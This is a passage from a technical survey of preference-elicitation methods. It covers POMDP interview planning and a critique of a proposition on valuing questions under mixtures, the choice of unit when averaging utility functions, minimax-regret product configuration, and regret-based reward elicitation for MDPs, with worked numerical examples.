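| Both outcomes in the favourite pair | 0.95 | 0.75 |

No choice of split point avoids the problem. Even if the user says yes at a point just below 1, the risky decision is worth almost 0.75 but never more. Each question on its own therefore has a value of zero, and a program that asks a question only when its value outweighs the burden of asking it will recommend the safe decision without asking anything.

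Two or three reliable answers are enough to identify the pair. After a yes about the second outcome, one question about the first identifies it. After a no, four pairs remain, and two more well-chosen questions are enough. The program asks 2.67 questions on average. Boutilier subtracted 0.02 per question here, so without discounting the interview is worth 0.95 − 0.053 = 0.897, compared with 0.75 for an immediate decision. He also assumed that 3 percent of answers are wrong. Even a program that never checked for mistakes would then average at least 0.82.

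Boutilier's program found sequences of this kind. On one path, the answers showed that the sixth, fourth and third outcomes were worth less than 0.9, which left only the first and second as the favourite pair. On another, they showed that the sixth and fifth were worth at least 0.9, and the program stopped after two questions.

The published Stanford program would keep asking questions in this example, although Boutilier wrote that the Stanford method asks none. The program stops only when the expected loss falls below a threshold, and the safe decision has an expected loss of 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, ten times the tighter threshold in the Stanford test. But every question has a myopic value of zero, so the program would have no basis for choosing among them. It might well ask for a more exact value of the safe outcome, which would reveal nothing about the favourite pair.

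A simple remedy is to look two or three questions ahead during the interview, and Boutilier agreed that the Stanford program could easily do this. However, it takes a lot of computation, and the user has to wait while it runs. With 20 outcomes and ten split points for each, there are 200 possible first questions. Each has two answers, and each answer has 200 possible follow-ups, so looking two questions ahead means evaluating 80,000 combinations. Looking three ahead means evaluating 32 million.

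It is hard to say how often a myopic program would get stuck in practice. Boutilier designed this example to make such a program fail, and left a systematic comparison of the two strategies to a longer version of the paper. The low average losses in the Stanford test suggest that single questions in that problem were useful enough for a myopic program to make progress.

### Calculating the interview in advance

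Boutilier chose to do most of the computation before the interview begins. The program would then have a policy for any starting belief, whereas looking ahead requires computing the questions again for each user. Standard POMDP methods could not produce this policy, because both the utilities and the split points vary continuously. He therefore used a quadratic function to approximate the value of asking about each outcome. Its inputs are the split point and the upper and lower bounds on every utility, so there are nine inputs for four outcomes and 41 for 20.

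To train these functions, the program picks a belief and a question, calculates the question's value by applying the equation for V once, and adjusts the function towards the result. Each such calculation is called a backup. The first backups assume that the program must decide after one question, so they are quick and exact. Later ones allow further questions and use the current approximations to value them. On a 933 MHz Pentium III, the early backups took at most a few minutes in each of the following problems, and the later ones took hours.

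| Problem | Later backups | Average time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 outcomes, 6 decisions | 160,000 | 0.074 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| 7 outcomes, 7 decisions | 160,000 | 0.173 seconds | 7.7 hours |
| 20 outcomes, 30 decisions | 240,000 | 0.57 seconds | 38 hours |

After this preparation, the program could choose its next action in a few hundredths of a second. One long computation could serve many interviews if the decisions and their effects stayed the same. Boutilier also tried a bidding problem with four goods in separate auctions and three possible bids for each. This gives 81 decisions and 16 outcomes, one for every set of goods the user might win. Each set had its own utility, so the program could represent a user who wants two goods together but has no use for either alone.

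Boutilier measured the quality of the approximation by the Bellman error, the difference between a function's estimate and the result of a fresh backup. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.025 in both the four-outcome and the seven-outcome problem. That is small compared with the difference between a good decision and a bad one, but in the seven-outcome problem it is larger than the 0.02 penalty for asking a question. The program therefore could not reliably determine whether another question was worth asking. In some runs, it asked several questions about the same outcome when it already had enough information to recommend the best decision.

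Boutilier reported that the program generally asked few questions but would frequently "become stuck in loops or ask nonsensical queries". He attributed this to the looseness of the approximate functions and planned to try more refined ones, including neural networks. An error in one of the paper's proofs suggests a further cause.

### An error in the treatment of mixtures

The program represents its belief as a mixture of simpler distributions, or components. When answers may be wrong, each answer splits a component in two, one part above the split point and one below it. A single component can become as many as 1,024 after ten questions, so the program discards those with low probability. Boutilier trained the functions only on single components and needed a rule for valuing a question under a mixture. His Proposition 1 states that the value is the weighted average of the question's values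 under the components:

Q(q, α₁P₁ + α₂P₂) = α₁Q(q, P₁) + α₂Q(q, P₂)

Q(q, P) is the value of asking question q under belief P, and α₁ and α₂ are the probabilities of the two components. In the proof, Boutilier replaced the value of the mixed belief after an answer with the average of the values for its components. This is valid for a fixed final decision, because expected utility is an average. But V is the value of the best action, and different components may call for different actions. A program that knew the right component could choose the best action for it, whereas a program with the mixed belief must choose one action for both. The correct relation is an inequality:

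V(α₁P₁ + α₂P₂) ≤ α₁V(P₁) + α₂V(P₂)

A function with this property is convex, and the paper notes that standard POMDP methods rely on the convexity of the value function. Proposition 1 therefore seems to give only an upper bound, with equality in special cases such as when the same action is best for both components.

In the example with options A and B, the program can describe A's utility as lying anywhere between 0 and 1, or as an equal mixture of one component from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 1. These are the same belief, so a question must have the same value under both descriptions. Suppose that answers are reliable, each question reduces utility by 0.08 and there is no discounting. Deciding immediately has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking whether A's utility is at least 0.5 raises this to 0.625 − 0.08 = 0.545, so the program should ask before deciding.

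A question about an outcome that neither option can produce is useless. Asking it reduces utility by 0.08 and leaves the program where it started, so its true value is 0.545 − 0.08 = 0.465. Under the mixture, however, B is best in the lower component and worth 0.5, while A is best in the upper component and worth 0.75 on average. The average of these two values is 0.625, so Proposition 1 gives the useless question a value of 0.625 − 0.08 = 0.545, the same as the useful question and more than an immediate decision. A program that followed the proposition exactly could ask the useless question, learn nothing that helps it choose, and have the same reason to ask it again.

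The ring of six outcomes has the same problem. In each of the six components of the starting belief, the favourite pair is known and the best decision is worth 0.95 without asking any questions. Under Proposition 1, every question is therefore worth 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, whichever outcome it concerns. Even with perfectly accurate functions, the program would have had no reason to prefer a question about the ring to one about the safe outcome. The sensible sequences that Boutilier reported must have come from small differences between the approximate functions, or from his extra safeguards. One safeguard allowed a question only if there was enough probability on both sides of the split point under the belief. This excludes questions with almost certain answers, but still allows questions whose answers are uncertain and irrelevant to the decision.

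Better approximations alone would therefore probably not have stopped the loops. The Bellman errors would not have revealed the mistake either, since the backups used the same proposition to value mixed beliefs. A low error shows that the functions agreed with the program's equations, which overvalued questions. Neither the POMDP model nor the argument for looking ahead on the ring depends on the proposition, and that argument is easy to check by hand. However, the paper lacks a sound method for computing the best interview for problems of a useful size.

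Doshi and Roy (2008), in *The Permutable POMDP*, found a faster method for problems with a simpler structure. In these problems, a user wants one of several things, such as a particular device switched on, and the program can ask an open question, ask the user to confirm a guess, or act on the guess. If every mistake is equally bad and every request equally easy to recognise, a belief of 90 percent for the television and 10 percent for the CD player calls for the same type of action as the reverse. The program can therefore sort the probabilities in descending order, solve only for the sorted belief, and apply the answer to the most likely request. With five possible requests, one sorted belief can represent up to 120 unsorted ones.

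In simulations with 5 to 50 requests, this method was several orders of magnitude faster than a standard POMDP algorithm and performed about equally well. Doshi and Roy acknowledged that the symmetry is a simplification, since some mistakes annoy users more than others. This simplification suits a media player much better than prenatal testing, where some mistakes are far more serious than others and the reason for asking questions is that patients' utilities differ.

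### Averages that depend on the unit

A POMDP program still takes its final decision by averaging over the utility functions that the user might have. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examined whether this average makes sense. Expected expected utility is expected utility averaged a second time, over utility functions:

EEU(d) = Σ P(u) × EU(d, u)

Boutilier warned that decisions based on this average are sensitive to exactly how the utility functions are represented, and he used the axioms of decision theory to examine when such decisions are sensible. In a footnote to the earlier *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, he had noted that the average requires certain "calibration assumptions" and advised the "disquieted reader" to think of utility as expected monetary value or some other substitute.

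The problem arises because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Suppose a user is equally likely to have either of two utility functions. The first gives decisions A and B expected utilities of 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0 and 0.6. Doubling every number in the second function doesn't change the preferences it describes.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 0 |
| Second function | 0 | 0.6 |
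| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second function, doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average after doubling | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The program recommends A before the doubling and B after it, although the user's possible preferences and their probabilities haven't changed. Adding a constant to the second function wouldn't change the recommendation, because both averages would rise by the same amount. Only the relative size of the units matters, and in this example the recommendation switches when the multiplier passes 5/3.

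Doubling a utility function has the same effect on the advice as doubling its odds. With the original numbers and probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, A averages 0.33 and B averages 0.40, so the program again recommends B. A probability distribution over utility functions is therefore incomplete unless the functions share a common unit. If one analyst says the second kind of user is twice as likely, and another says the stakes are twice as high for that kind, their programs will give identical recommendations.

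The problem remains if an adviser gives up probabilities and uses the minimax regret rule, which picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the original numbers, A has a regret of 0 under the first function and 0.6 under the second, so its largest regret is 0.6. B's largest regret is 1, so the rule picks A. After the doubling, A's largest regret is 1.2 while B's is still 1, so the rule picks B.

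The other quantities in the Stanford method, expected loss and value of information, have the same weakness. Both are differences between average utilities, so rescaling one utility function can change which question the program asks and when it stops. The problem shrinks as the program learns more about the user. Once the answers have ruled out the first function, B is the best decision in any unit. The unit also makes no difference when one decision is best under every remaining utility function. The unit matters when the program must accept a loss under one utility function to avoid a loss under another, which is usual in a short interview.

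The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern can provide a common unit only if the adviser has a consistent ranking of gambles over pairs, each made up of an outcome and the utility function of the person who receives it. One gamble might give A to someone with the first function, and another might give B to someone with the second. If the rankings satisfy the axioms, they determine one utility function for all the pairs, which fixes the relative size of the original functions' units. The user's ordinary choices don't supply such rankings, because nobody chooses between having one set of tastes and having another.

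Houlding developed foundations of this kind for a decision maker who is unsure of her own preferences. He argued that traditional axioms are enough to justify maximising the average over her possible utilities. He treated constructing utilities that share a common scale (commensurable utilities) as a separate step.

### Shared best and worst outcomes

The usual way to fix the unit is to give all the utility functions the same two reference points. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls the best and worst outcomes "anchor outcomes" and gives them utilities of 1 and 0. Under this convention, nobody can double one function alone. Doubling the second function in the example would raise the utility of its best outcome to 2, and restoring that to 1 would halve all the function's utilities, returning B to 0.6. Standard gambles produce utilities on this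 scale directly.

This solution assumes that the same outcomes are best and worst under every utility function the user might have. On the ring of six outcomes, each outcome is near the top for two of the favourite pairs and near the bottom for the other four, so none can serve as an anchor. The standard gambles there need a best and a worst outcome from outside the example's seven outcomes. An interviewer can at least check the assumption by asking the user which outcomes she considers best and worst.

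The convention also assumes that the step from the worst outcome to the best is equally important under every utility function, and a standard gamble cannot test that. For example, a travel adviser may not know whether a customer is easy-going or particular about holidays. Both types would most like a world tour and least like a cancelled trip, so they share the same anchors. The easy-going type gives the mountains a utility of 0.9 and the seaside 0.4, while the particular type gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the two types are equally likely, the mountains average 0.7 and the seaside 0.6, so the adviser should book the mountains.

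Now suppose that the easy-going type would pay $200 to have the tour instead of a cancelled trip, and the particular type would pay $2,000. Measured in money, the mountains are worth $180 to the first type and $1,000 to the second, an average of $590. The seaside is worth $80 and $1,600, an average of $840. The adviser should now book the seaside. Both scales describe each type's preferences among holidays correctly, but they differ in how much weight they give one type's disappointment relative to the other's.

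Boutilier's suggestion of using money is reasonable if a dollar matters equally to the customer whichever type she turns out to be. It is less convincing for a probability distribution learned from many people, because wealthy people would pay more for the same improvement and so have more influence on the average. The Stanford researchers relied on anchors for their database, and Chajewska and colleagues assumed in 1998 that its utilities were already on a common scale. The anchors set death at 0 and the best pregnancy at 1, so a woman who would risk death only for a very large benefit counts as much as one who would risk it more readily. This may be a fair way to treat different women, but it is a judgement that their answers to standard gambles cannot confirm.

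The anchors also determine how large the penalty for asking a question really is. A penalty of 0.02 is 2 percent of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. For someone choosing a holiday, that could be reasonable for a minute of attention. If the worst outcome is death, answering one yes-or-no question is as bad as a 2 percent risk of dying, which no patient would accept. The penalty must be much smaller when the stakes are that high, and a program that kept the penalties from Boutilier's examples would stop asking far too early.

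Researchers still choose the unit by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies elicitation to policies for heart transplants, uses utility functions that are weighted sums of several attributes. It fixes the overall size of the weights by requiring either the weights or their squares to add up to 1. The paper treats the two conventions as equivalent because each can be converted into the other, and they are equivalent for describing a single utility function.

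When a program averages over several utility functions, the way their weights are scaled can change which option ranks higher. Suppose there are two attributes, and a user is equally likely to care only about the first or to care about both equally. Option A scores 0.5 on the first attribute and 0.8 on the second, while option B scores 0.8 and 0. If the weights must add up to 1, the two possible sets are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). A then averages 0.575 and B averages 0.6, so B ranks higher. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1 instead, the first set is unchanged and the second becomes (0.71, 0.71). A then averages 0.71 and B averages 0.68, so A ranks higher.

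## Product configuration with bounds instead of probabilities: minimax regret

A program can average over utility functions only if it has their probabilities. The Stanford group estimated them from 51 interviews, but a company that advises customers on cars or houses may have no such records. In the early 2000s, Boutilier's group in Toronto began writing programs that need only a lower and an upper bound on each utility. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applies this method to product configuration, where a customer wants the best combination of features that a seller can supply.

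### Reasons for dropping the prior

Boutilier had worked with probabilities himself, and his group's objections to them were mostly practical. A reasonable prior over the utility functions of a wide range of users is hard to develop, and computing with one usually requires approximations, as it did in the Stanford and POMDP programs. Bounds are easier to obtain and maintain, and they allow simpler algorithms. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, found the same difficulty in auctions and other games. For example, a bidder may know that a rival values an item between $100 and $200 but not know which values in that range are more likely.

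Boutilier and colleagues also wanted a guarantee for the individual customer. One woman in the Stanford test had lost 0.28 even though the expected loss was low. In procurement, where companies choose among suppliers, the lack of a guarantee had already caused disputes with clients who used automated elicitation. These clients did not want to "leave money on the table", however small the odds, and asked for a firm limit on how much they could have saved by answering more questions.

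### Three levels of regret

Suppose U is the set of all utility functions that fit the current bounds. Boutilier and colleagues defined minimax regret in three steps:

R(x, y) = the largest value of u(y) − u(x), over all u in U
MR(x) = the largest value of R(x, y), over all available products y
MMR = the smallest value of MR(x), over all available products x

The pairwise regret R(x, y) is the most a customer could lose by getting x instead of y. The maximum regret MR(x) is the most she could lose by getting x instead of the best product for her. This is the loss she would suffer if an opponent heard the recommendation and then chose her utility function to make the loss as large as possible. The program recommends the product with the smallest maximum regret, and that regret is the minimax regret, MMR.

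The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in the 1950s for decisions that depend on an unknown state of the world, such as the weather. Around 2001, researchers began to apply it to unknown utility functions, first for single decisions and later for policies.

A more familiar cautious rule is maximin, which picks the decision whose worst possible utility is highest. The two rules can disagree even with two products and two possible utility functions:

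| | First function | Second function | Worst utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| X | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Maximin picks S, because S is worth at least 3 and X could be worth only 2. But S falls 6 short of the best product if the customer has the first function, and X falls only 1 short if she has the second. Minimax regret therefore picks X. Maximin ignores how much the alternatives would have been worth, so it can give up a large possible gain to avoid a small loss. Both rules, like averaging, require the two functions to share a scale.

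Oddly, adding a product can change which of the existing products minimax regret favours, which cannot happen with maximin. Suppose the seller adds a product Y, worth 0 under the first function and 10 under the second. The largest regrets are now 7 for S, 8 for X and 9 for Y, so the rule switches from X to S, although S and X have not changed and Y is the worst of the three by this measure. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledged that this violates the principle of irrelevant alternatives, and noted that Savage himself could not give a "categorical" defence of the rule.

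They replied that they used regret to measure a program's ignorance of the user's utility function, not to describe how a person should feel about a decision. The oddity remains, but it matters less if the program keeps asking questions. Once the minimax regret falls to 0.1, the recommended product's utility is within 0.1 of the best for that customer, and switching to another product with the same guarantee can lower her utility by at most 0.1.

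### Products made of features

A car or a house has many features, and some combinations are impossible. For example, no luxury sedan in the car-rental problem has a four-cylinder engine. Boutilier and colleagues wrote such facts as hard constraints, which every recommended product must satisfy. They assumed that the utility function is a sum of smaller functions that may share features, like the ones Chajewska and Koller had tried to learn. They then put bounds on each value of these smaller functions.

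Their illustration has three features that matter to the customer: A, B and C. Every product must have A or B, and it must have B or C. This leaves five products, which can be named by their features: ABC, AB, AC, BC and B. The utility of a product is the sum of one number for A and B and another for B and C, with these bounds:

| Combination of A and B | Bounds | Combination of B and C | Bounds |
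|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 to 17 | Both | 2 to 4 |
| A without B | 5 to 8 | B without C | 0 to 10 |
| B without A | 10 to 11 | C without B | 4 to 8 |
| Neither | 0 to 3 | Neither | 0 to 5 |

The total utility of AB lies between 9 and 27, and that of ABC between 11 and 21. Both products have A and B, and that combination adds the same amount to both totals, whatever it is worth to the customer. The totals differ only in the other number, so the pairwise regret of getting AB instead of ABC is at most 4 − 0 = 4, not 21 − 9 = 12, the difference between the highest total for ABC and the lowest for AB.

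The same calculation gives the regret for the other pairs. AB's regret is largest against AC, at (8 − 9) + (8 − 0) = 7. Every other product has a maximum regret of at least 10, so the program recommends AB. Maximin would pick BC, which is worth at least 12, but BC has a maximum regret of 15.

A product configuration involves no chance, so a customer's complete ranking of the products would be enough to find the best one. Boutilier and colleagues still used numerical utilities because their program usually stops before it has the full ranking, and whether it should stop depends on how much better another product might be.

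### A search through billions of products

With five products, the program could simply compare every pair. The two realistic test problems were much larger:

| | Rental cars | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 26 | 20 |
| Possible combinations | 61,917,360,000 | 47,775,744 |
| Smaller utility functions | 36 | 29 |

Boutilier and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables describe the recommended product x. The program must find the x that makes a number M as small as possible, subject to one condition for every available product y:

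M ≥ R(x, y)

Standard software can solve such problems, but not with billions of conditions. The solution is to start with very few and add others only when they turn out to matter, a technique called constraint generation. The program finds the best product against a short list of rivals. It then searches for the rival that would cause the greatest regret and adds it to the list. In the example with five products, the steps are as follows:

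| Rivals on the list | Best product against them | Regret against them | Its maximum regret | Most damaging rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC | 0 | 10 | B |
| ABC, B | AB | 4 | 7 | AC |
| ABC, B, AC | AB | 7 | 7 | AC |

The true minimax regret lies between the two regret figures in each row. The regret against the listed rivals is a lower bound because the list may lack a damaging rival. Since some other product might do better, the maximum regret is an upper bound. The program has found the answer when the two figures are equal.

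With manually chosen bounds, the program needed only 63 rivals and 15 seconds for the car-rental problem, and seven rivals and 0.48 seconds for the houses, on a 3 GHz computer. It can also stop early and give a range for the minimax regret. In a harder version of the car-rental problem, the full search took 57 rivals and about 25 seconds, but the first ten rivals took only 1.7 seconds and produced most of the improvement in the lower limit. After each answer from the customer, the program can start from the rivals it has already found, since one answer changes the problem only slightly.

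### Which question to ask

If the minimax regret is too high, the program asks a bound query about one of the values in the smaller functions. The simplest strategy is to halve the largest gap, which means choosing the value with the widest bounds and asking whether it lies above their midpoint. In a model with n values, this strategy is guaranteed to halve an upper limit on the minimax regret every n questions. With 150 values, the guarantee would require at least 475 questions to bring the regret down from 18 percent to 2 percent of the best utility.

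This strategy also wastes questions. If the bounds on having neither A nor B were 0 and 20, the program would ask about that combination first, although no product can have it. Boutilier and colleagues proposed the current-solution strategy to avoid such questions. With this strategy, the program considers only the recommended product and its most damaging rival, and asks about whichever of their values has the widest bounds. In the example, these are AB and AC, and the widest bounds are the 0 and 10 for B without C, so the program asks whether this value is at least 5. If the user says yes, the minimax regret falls from 7 to 2 and AB remains the recommendation. If the user says no, the minimax regret falls to 5 and the recommendation changes to ABC.

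The current-solution strategy computes the minimax regret before every question. The optimistic-pessimistic strategy avoids this by considering the product with the highest possible utility and the product with the highest guaranteed utility, which are much easier to find. Boutilier and colleagues also tried asking about the available product with the widest range of utility, and about whether the most promising product could turn out to be worse than the next most promising one.

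They tested the strategies on simulated customers, with 45 trials for each problem. In each trial, they drew a random utility function within the initial bounds and used it to answer every question correctly. The table gives the average minimax regret as a percentage of the best utility.

| Strategy | Rental cars, starting at 18% | Houses, starting at 40% | Seconds per question (cars, houses) |
|---|---|---|---|
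| Current solution | Under 2% after 80 questions, almost zero by 160 | Under 5% after about 120 | 83, 14 |
| Current solution with a time limit | Almost the same | Almost the same | 5, 5 |
| Optimistic-pessimistic | Also very good | Almost the same | 0.1, 0.1 |

The strategy based on the widest range of utility was much slower on the cars, and the strategy of halving the largest gap was slower still. Both did reasonably well on the houses. The strategy based on the two most promising products made almost no progress on either problem. In small artificial problems, Boutilier and colleagues could also calculate the average effect of every possible midpoint question and ask the best one. The current-solution and optimistic-pessimistic strategies did nearly as well with less computation.

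It is unclear how many questions the method saved for rental cars, because Boutilier and colleagues report that the model had 435 values in one part of the paper and 150 in another. The 160 questions therefore amount to about one for every three values or about one for each. Few people would answer 160 questions to rent a car, and the researchers considered that number reasonable only for high-stakes decisions. However, they chose large problems to test the limits of the computation, and most of the improvement came in the first half of the interview.

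### Decisions with uncertain results

A bidder or traveller does not know exactly what will result from a decision. In 2003, Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, applied the method to such cases, using standard-gamble questions to set bounds on the utility of each outcome. The pairwise regret of decision d against decision e is again a simple sum:

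R(d, e) = Σ [P(o | e) − P(o | d)] × u(o)

To maximize the sum, the program sets u(o) to its upper bound for every outcome more likely under e and to its lower bound for every outcome more likely under d.

Wang and Boutilier compared three ways to value a question, because a question may help a great deal after one answer and not at all after the other. Suppose there are three options whose utilities could each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The minimax regret is 1, because any option could be worth 0 while another is worth 1. The program then asks whether the first option is worth at least p. If the answer is yes, it can recommend that option with a maximum regret of 1 − p, an improvement of p. If the answer is no, the minimax regret stays at 1, because either of the other two options could still be worth 0 while the remaining one is worth 1.

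If the program values each question by its less helpful answer, every question is worth zero and the interview ends. If it takes the simple average of the two improvements, the value is p/2, which is highest at p = 1. But the user will almost certainly say no to that question, so the program will learn nothing and ask it again. The third method weights the improvements by how likely the answers are. If all utilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a yes has probability 1 − p, so the expected improvement is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Wang and Boutilier proved that this method always finds a useful question as long as any regret remains.

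They tested the methods on 40 simulated bidders in simultaneous auctions for three goods. There were eight outcomes, with utilities from 0 to 1, and 27 possible combinations of bids. With the expected improvement, the average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. With the simple average, it was still 0.18 after 40 questions, worse than with random questions. With the less helpful answer, the program always stopped within five questions, leaving an average minimax regret of 0.8. The expected improvement also did best with four goods, and it easily outperformed random questions in a choice among 20 flights, where the outcomes included delays, missed connections and lost hotel rooms.

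### Questions about parts of a product

Standard gambles about complete outcomes become impractical when a product has 26 features, because people struggle to consider more than five or six at a time. The car and house program avoided this problem by asking about only a few features at once, but such questions can be ambiguous when the smaller functions overlap. In the example with A, B and C, the values of the combinations are not unique. One could add 5 to both entries with B in the first column of combinations and subtract 5 from both entries with B in the second without changing any product's utility. Whether B without C is worth at least 5 therefore has no definite answer.

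Boutilier and colleagues recognised that the functions needed a common scale, and suggested calibrating them with amounts of money or a few extra questions. Darius Braziunas and Boutilier gave a full solution in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, first published in 2007. Because C shares a function with B, their program fixes C at a reference value, such as its value in an ordinary model, before asking about A and B. It then asks the customer to compare one combination of A and B with another, or with a gamble between the best and worst combinations, while everything else stays the same.

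These local questions establish values only within each small function. To determine how much each function matters relative to the others, the program must also ask about complete products. For each function, it asks about two products, one with the best combination of that function's features and one with the worst, with all other features at their reference values. The new car-rental model had 13 small functions, so it required questions about only 26 such products.

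Braziunas and Boutilier tested this approach on a car-rental model with 378 values and on a database of 186 apartments, with 20 simulated customers for each. With the cars, the average minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even for strategies that asked only local questions. The exception was a strategy that used only local comparisons, which worked well for about the first ten questions and then fell behind. Only the strategies that also asked about complete products reduced the regret to zero. The program took about a second to update its recommendation after each answer.

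### Mistaken answers

These experiments used only simulated users, who never made mistakes. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, objected that methods based on minimax regret cannot handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. A program that keeps only bounds cannot recover from a mistake, and neither could the Stanford program.

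The guarantee no longer holds if the customer answers a query wrongly. Suppose B without C is worth 8 to her in the earlier example, but she mistakenly answers that it is worth less than 5. The program recommends ABC and guarantees that she can lose at most 5. Her actual loss could be as high as (11 − 9) + (8 − 2) = 8, if product B is the best one for her. A later contradiction will not reveal the mistake, because each bound query concerns a value inside the current bounds, so either answer is consistent with her earlier ones.

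Boutilier and colleagues suggested that the program could accept "I don't know" from customers who find two options almost equally good, and record that the two utilities are close. This would prevent some errors near the point of indifference, but not those of a customer who misunderstands a question. They wrote that such tools would need to cope with typical human errors before they could be widely used, and left the problem for later work.

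Campigotto and colleagues used a different method in their program, CLEO, which repeatedly asks the user to compare two products and fits a utility function to all the answers. The function does not have to agree with every answer, so a wrong answer can distort the estimate without ruling out the user's true utility function, and later answers can correct the distortion. In simulations with inaccurate answers, CLEO recovered from poor early choices. But it recommends the best product under its current estimate, which does not by itself limit how much the user could lose if that estimate is wrong.

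### Improbable utility functions

Another objection is that minimax regret lets a very unlikely utility function determine the decision. Suppose the two functions in the comparison of S and X each have a probability of almost one half, and a third function, with a probability of one in a million, gives S a utility of 20 and X a utility of 0. X has an expected utility of about 5.5, and S has about 3. But the third function raises X's largest regret to 20, while S's stays at 6, so minimax regret now picks S.

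Boutilier and colleagues answered that a few questions usually remove such cases. In this example, the program can ask whether S is worth at least 10. If the user answers no, that rules out the third function, and the program recommends X again. They therefore considered the worry about excessive caution largely unfounded. This is convincing when the user has time for more questions, but if she has to decide immediately, the improbable function still determines the recommendation.

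A program can also keep a prior but use it only to choose questions. The expected-improvement method uses the prior to calculate the probabilities of the two possible answers, while the recommendation and the guarantee depend only on the bounds. If the prior is wrong, the program may ask unnecessary questions, but the guarantee still holds if the bounds and the answers are correct. Wang and Boutilier tested this on flights from Toronto to San Francisco, with simulated travellers whose utilities clustered around typical values. With a rough approximation of the true distribution, the program found the best flight for every traveller within four questions. With a uniform prior, which was badly wrong for these travellers, regret still fell very quickly.

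The guarantee requires a longer interview. In the auctions for three goods, the recommended bids were on average within 0.1 of the best after five questions, but the program took up to 20 questions to guarantee this. A bidder who trusted the prior enough to accept a low expected loss could have stopped much sooner.

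## Server allocation with an imprecise reward function: minimax regret for policies

The simulated bidders and travellers each made a single decision. A data centre that shares its computers among several applications needs a policy, because it has to decide again whenever demand changes. Kevin Regan and Boutilier extended minimax regret to policies in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (presented at a conference in 2009, posted online in 2012). Their model, the imprecise-reward MDP, has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but a set of possible reward functions instead of one. The set might contain, for example, all functions between a lower and an upper bound for each state and action.

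Their server problem had 90 states and ten actions. A problem of this size arises when two servers share up to three units of capacity and each has three levels of demand. The capacity can be divided in ten ways, counting those that leave some unused, and each action is one of these divisions. A state consists of the current division and the two levels of demand, which gives 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 states.

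### Why rewards are harder to specify than dynamics

The dynamics of an MDP are its transition probabilities. A data centre can estimate them from logs of how often demand rises or falls, and the estimates are the same for every user. Rewards depend on what a particular user wants, so they cannot be estimated from logs unless the objective is simple to measure. A program that learns by trial and error has the same difficulty, because somebody must still define the reward it observes.

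Regan and Boutilier gave several reasons why a reward function is difficult to define. Users have to turn a rough sense that some states are good and others bad into exact numbers for every state and action, and people do this poorly even for single outcomes. The next user may need different numbers. Users may also confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-term value. For example, if a system helps a person with dementia wash her hands, her caregiver may want to give a high reward for turning on the tap, because that leads to clean hands. If clean hands have their own reward, the program then counts the same benefit twice.

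In the server problem, a computer answers the queries. There is generally no formula for how well an application will run with a given share of the capacity, so the data centre has to run a demanding calculation to find out. A program that chooses a good policy after fewer queries therefore saves computing time, rather than the caregiver's time as it would in the handwashing example.

### Visitation frequencies and regret

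The value of a policy depends on how often it earns each reward. The visitation frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less:

f(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of rewards:

V(f, r) = Σ f(s, a) × r(s, a)

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy moves from state A to state B at the first step and then stays there. The move has a frequency of 1, and staying in B has a frequency of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The value is the reward for the move plus nine times the reward for staying. If each reward is uncertain by 1 point, an error in the reward for the move can change the value by up to 1, and an error in the reward for staying can change it by up to 9. Rewards in states that the policy never reaches do not affect its value.

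Frequencies and policies determine each other. The program recovers the policy in a state by dividing the frequency of each action there by the state's total frequency. It can therefore search over frequencies, provided they are consistent with the dynamics, meaning that each state's total equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states. These conditions are linear equations, which standard software handles well.

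The three levels of regret are the same as for products, with policies in place of products and reward functions in place of utility functions. The minimax regret is the smallest value, over all policies f, of:

MR(f) = the largest value of V(g, r) − V(f, r), over all rival policies g and possible reward functions r

The imagined opponent now picks a rival policy and a reward function. A policy may choose its actions at random, so the program can also randomize, which it did not do for products.

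### A route with an unknown cost

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route that costs 3 or a short one whose cost c could be anything from 0 to 10. If it always takes the long route, it loses 3 when the short one turns out to be free. If it always takes the short route, it loses 7 when that route costs 10. It can reduce the largest loss by taking the short route with some probability q:

| Probability of the short route | Expected loss if c = 0 | Expected loss if c = 10 | Largest regret |
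|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The loss is 3(1 − q) when c is 0 and 7q when c is 10, and for any c in between, it is at most the larger of these two. Increasing q reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the best q makes them equal. Solving 3(1 − q) = 7q gives q = 0.3 and a minimax regret of 2.1.

The limit of 2.1 applies to the average loss over the robot's random choices. On any one trip, the robot may take the short route and lose 7. The average is the right measure for a server that makes thousands of similar decisions. Someone who makes the trip once and wants a firm limit on the loss would do better to take the long route, which loses at most 3.

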